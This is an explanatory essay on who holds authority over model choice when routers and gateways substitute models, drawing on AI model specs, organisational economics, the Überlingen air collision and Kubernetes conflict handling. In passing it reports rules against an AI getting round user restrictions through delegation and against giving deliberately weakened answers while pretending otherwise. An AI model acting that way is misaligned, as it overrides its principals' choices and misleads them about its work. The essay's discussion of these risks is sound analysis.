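Quoted text, tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

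The new version protects explicit instructions more strongly. Cornelißen notes that preferences a model infers from context may never outrank an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. Mowshowitz quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out consequences a person may have missed, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made.

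These rules apply to models. If they also bound routers, a router couldn't replace Heron Large merely because it inferred that the firm would prefer a cheaper answer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the roles as follows: OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. A router can choose a model before any model has read the conversation, and the chosen model's name is usually a setting in the request, outside the messages that the chain of command ranks. If a gateway replaces Heron Large with Heron Small, Heron Small could therefore follow every instruction in the right order even though the firm chose a different model.

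The ranking also depends on the infrastructure. OpenAI explains in the 2025 version that the application, not the model, sets each message's role. Suppose the law firm's gateway adds "keep answers under 100 words" to each request and labels it as a developer instruction. The model should give that instruction priority over a lawyer's request for a full analysis, even if whoever wrote the instruction has no authority over legal work.

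OpenAI's Model Spec does apply when a model itself makes the routing decisions. Mowshowitz reports that the new version includes a note that GPT shouldn't get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If a user tells an orchestrator built on GPT to keep its subagents on a small model, the orchestrator shouldn't start a separate program that calls a large one. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

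Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should think and behave, uses a looser ranking. *Claude's new constitution* names three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and end users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict, and users have some protections that operators can't remove.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) does not govern a router either. It is "the final authority on our vision for Claude", and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and its training consistent with it, but a rule that sends a blocked request to another model is neither guidance for Claude nor training.

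Under its constitution, Claude should not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise. For Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, Anthropic planned to weaken some answers from outside the model without telling the user. Claude would have violated the constitution if it had chosen to do this itself. Anthropic's plan arguably violated only the constitution's spirit, although one of the three methods did involve extra training. A provider that wants its router to follow users' choices has to make a separate promise about the router.

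### Keeping the title and losing the power

Even a clear right to choose may give little control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has the right to pick a project, and she and a subordinate each try to find out which is best. If the boss succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because their interests overlap enough and a blind choice could be disastrous.

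Let E be the probability that the boss finds out and e the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate then decides with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the law firm's developer can choose among three models and knows the best one for 60% of tasks, while a router that makes recommendations correctly identifies it for 80%. The router's recommendations effectively determine the choice for 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of tasks. If the supplier expands the menu to forty models and the developer knows the best one for only 10% of tasks, that share rises to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, even though the developer has the same rights as before.

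This loss of control can be worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. Similarly, a vendor has less reason to improve a router whose recommendations customers ignore. Delegation works less well when the two parties want different things, as a provider and its customer sometimes do.

A silent override takes away control more directly, because even a boss who knows better can't overrule a proposal she never sees.

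Someone who writes a default can gain real authority without overriding anything. When the clinic's vendor accepted the suggested fallback list, the gateway company in practice chose model B.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems, known as TCAS, issued coordinated commands for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend.

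The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died. The controller did not know about the TCAS orders because the system did not transmit them to the ground and he missed the DHL crew's radio report.

The planes would probably have stayed apart if both crews had relied on TCAS, or if both had relied on the controller. One plane would have climbed and the other descended under TCAS, while under the controller's orders alone the Russian plane would have descended and the DHL plane would have stayed level. German investigators found that the international rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Russian airline's manual treated TCAS as secondary to the controller.

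In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller then stops giving that plane instructions to manoeuvre until the conflict is over.

This precedent gives an automatic system priority over a human, but under conditions that a cost router rarely meets. TCAS has one purpose, which everyone involved shares, and only seconds to achieve it. It coordinates with the other plane, and its priority ends when the danger has passed. The crew hears the order and can refuse it in an emergency. By contrast, the law firm's gateway could keep sending leases to Heron Small for the rest of the day without telling anyone, even though the lawyer could have waited.

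The accident is more useful as a warning about unclear priority. Suppose the clinic's gateway moves requests from the overloaded model A to model B. On the same day, the provider retires model B and redirects its requests to model A. The requests end up back in model A's queue, although each rule makes sense alone. The companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance which layer handles an overload and having that layer report what it has done.

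### A conflict instead of a silent winner

Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of machines, lets people, scripts and automatic controllers edit the same configuration. Its server-side apply feature, generally available since 2021, handles competing settings by recording which of them manages each field. If one applies a different value to a field that another manages, the server rejects the change and reports a conflict that names the current manager.

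The second writer can then force the change and become the field's recorded manager, drop the field from its request and leave the current value alone, or adopt the current value and share management of the field.

A gateway could treat the choice of model the same way. The developer would manage the model field and the administrator would manage the spending limit. If the rule attempted to write "Heron Small" when the budget ran out, the gateway would return a conflict naming the developer. The administrator could still give the rule permission to force the change, but the record would show who had given that permission.

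Kubernetes also lets people deliberately hand a decision to an optimizer. For example, someone can let an autoscaler set how many copies of a program run. They have to let the autoscaler take over the field that holds this number before removing that field from their own configuration, because otherwise the number may fall back to its default of one. A router could offer a similar handover to operators who want automatic selection for some tasks but not others.

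The protection applies only when the second writer uses the apply method. An ordinary update can still change the value and take over the field without a conflict. The Kubernetes documentation also recommends that automatic controllers force changes to the objects they own and manage, since they may have no way to resolve a conflict. The feature therefore makes competing claims visible, but people still have to decide which one takes priority.

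### Where the positions part

The four positions differ less than the arguments about menus suggest. All of them allow automatic selection for people who want it, and none requires secrecy. Altman promised after the GPT-5 launch that ChatGPT would show which model was answering, and Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible.

They differ over what should happen when the chosen model can't or shouldn't answer and nobody has approved a substitute:

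| Rule | The budget for Heron Large runs out before it reads a lease | A classifier blocks Fable from summarising the toxicology laboratory's lease |
|---|---|---|
| The selection binds | The gateway returns an error, and the lawyer waits or asks for more money | The provider refuses, and the lawyer decides whether to try Opus |
| The optimizer decides | Heron Small reads the lease | Opus reads the lease |
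| Override for safety only | The gateway returns an error, because the reason is cost | Opus reads the lease, with a notice |
| The stakes decide | The lease waits if the client will sign without another check, but Heron Small may answer a simple question about parking, with a notice | Opus reads the lease, with a notice, if a lawyer will check the summary |

In the budget case, returning an error is consistent with both the developer's choice of model and the administrator's spending limit. If the firm also wants the administrator to decide which model is good enough for leases, it should say so and tell the developer.

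The rule about safety and cost applies to providers, so strictly it doesn't settle a dispute inside the firm. Its reasoning still points to an error, because no stranger is at risk and the firm can decide for itself whether to spend more.

In the toxicology case, all four rules allow the provider to withhold Fable, because even a binding selection doesn't oblige a company to do work it has good reason to refuse. The rules differ only on whether Opus should replace Fable automatically. The switch matters little to a lawyer who wants a quick summary, but a great deal to a firm whose client has approved only one model. A setting that the firm chooses beforehand can satisfy both, as Anthropic's option to pause instead of switching already does in its own apps.

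A harder disagreement is over who should judge the case. The law firm usually knows more than its provider about what a mistaken lease would cost and bears much of that cost, which favours letting the firm choose the substitute. But someone planning a cyberattack may also know more than the provider about the danger, and has a strong reason to hide it. That favours giving the provider a veto, as long as someone outside the company can check how it uses that power.

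A binding selection is hardest to justify in an emergency for which nobody has left instructions. Suppose a hospital uses model A to decide which incoming messages need a nurse immediately, and the model fails at three in the morning. If the software returns an error and nobody is watching, an urgent message may wait until morning. Model B, even untested, would probably be better than nothing, as long as the software alerted the staff. But if a nurse is on duty and can read the messages, showing the nurse an error may be safer than ranking the messages with an untested model. The hospital can settle the question in advance by testing and naming a substitute, or by deciding whom the software should call.
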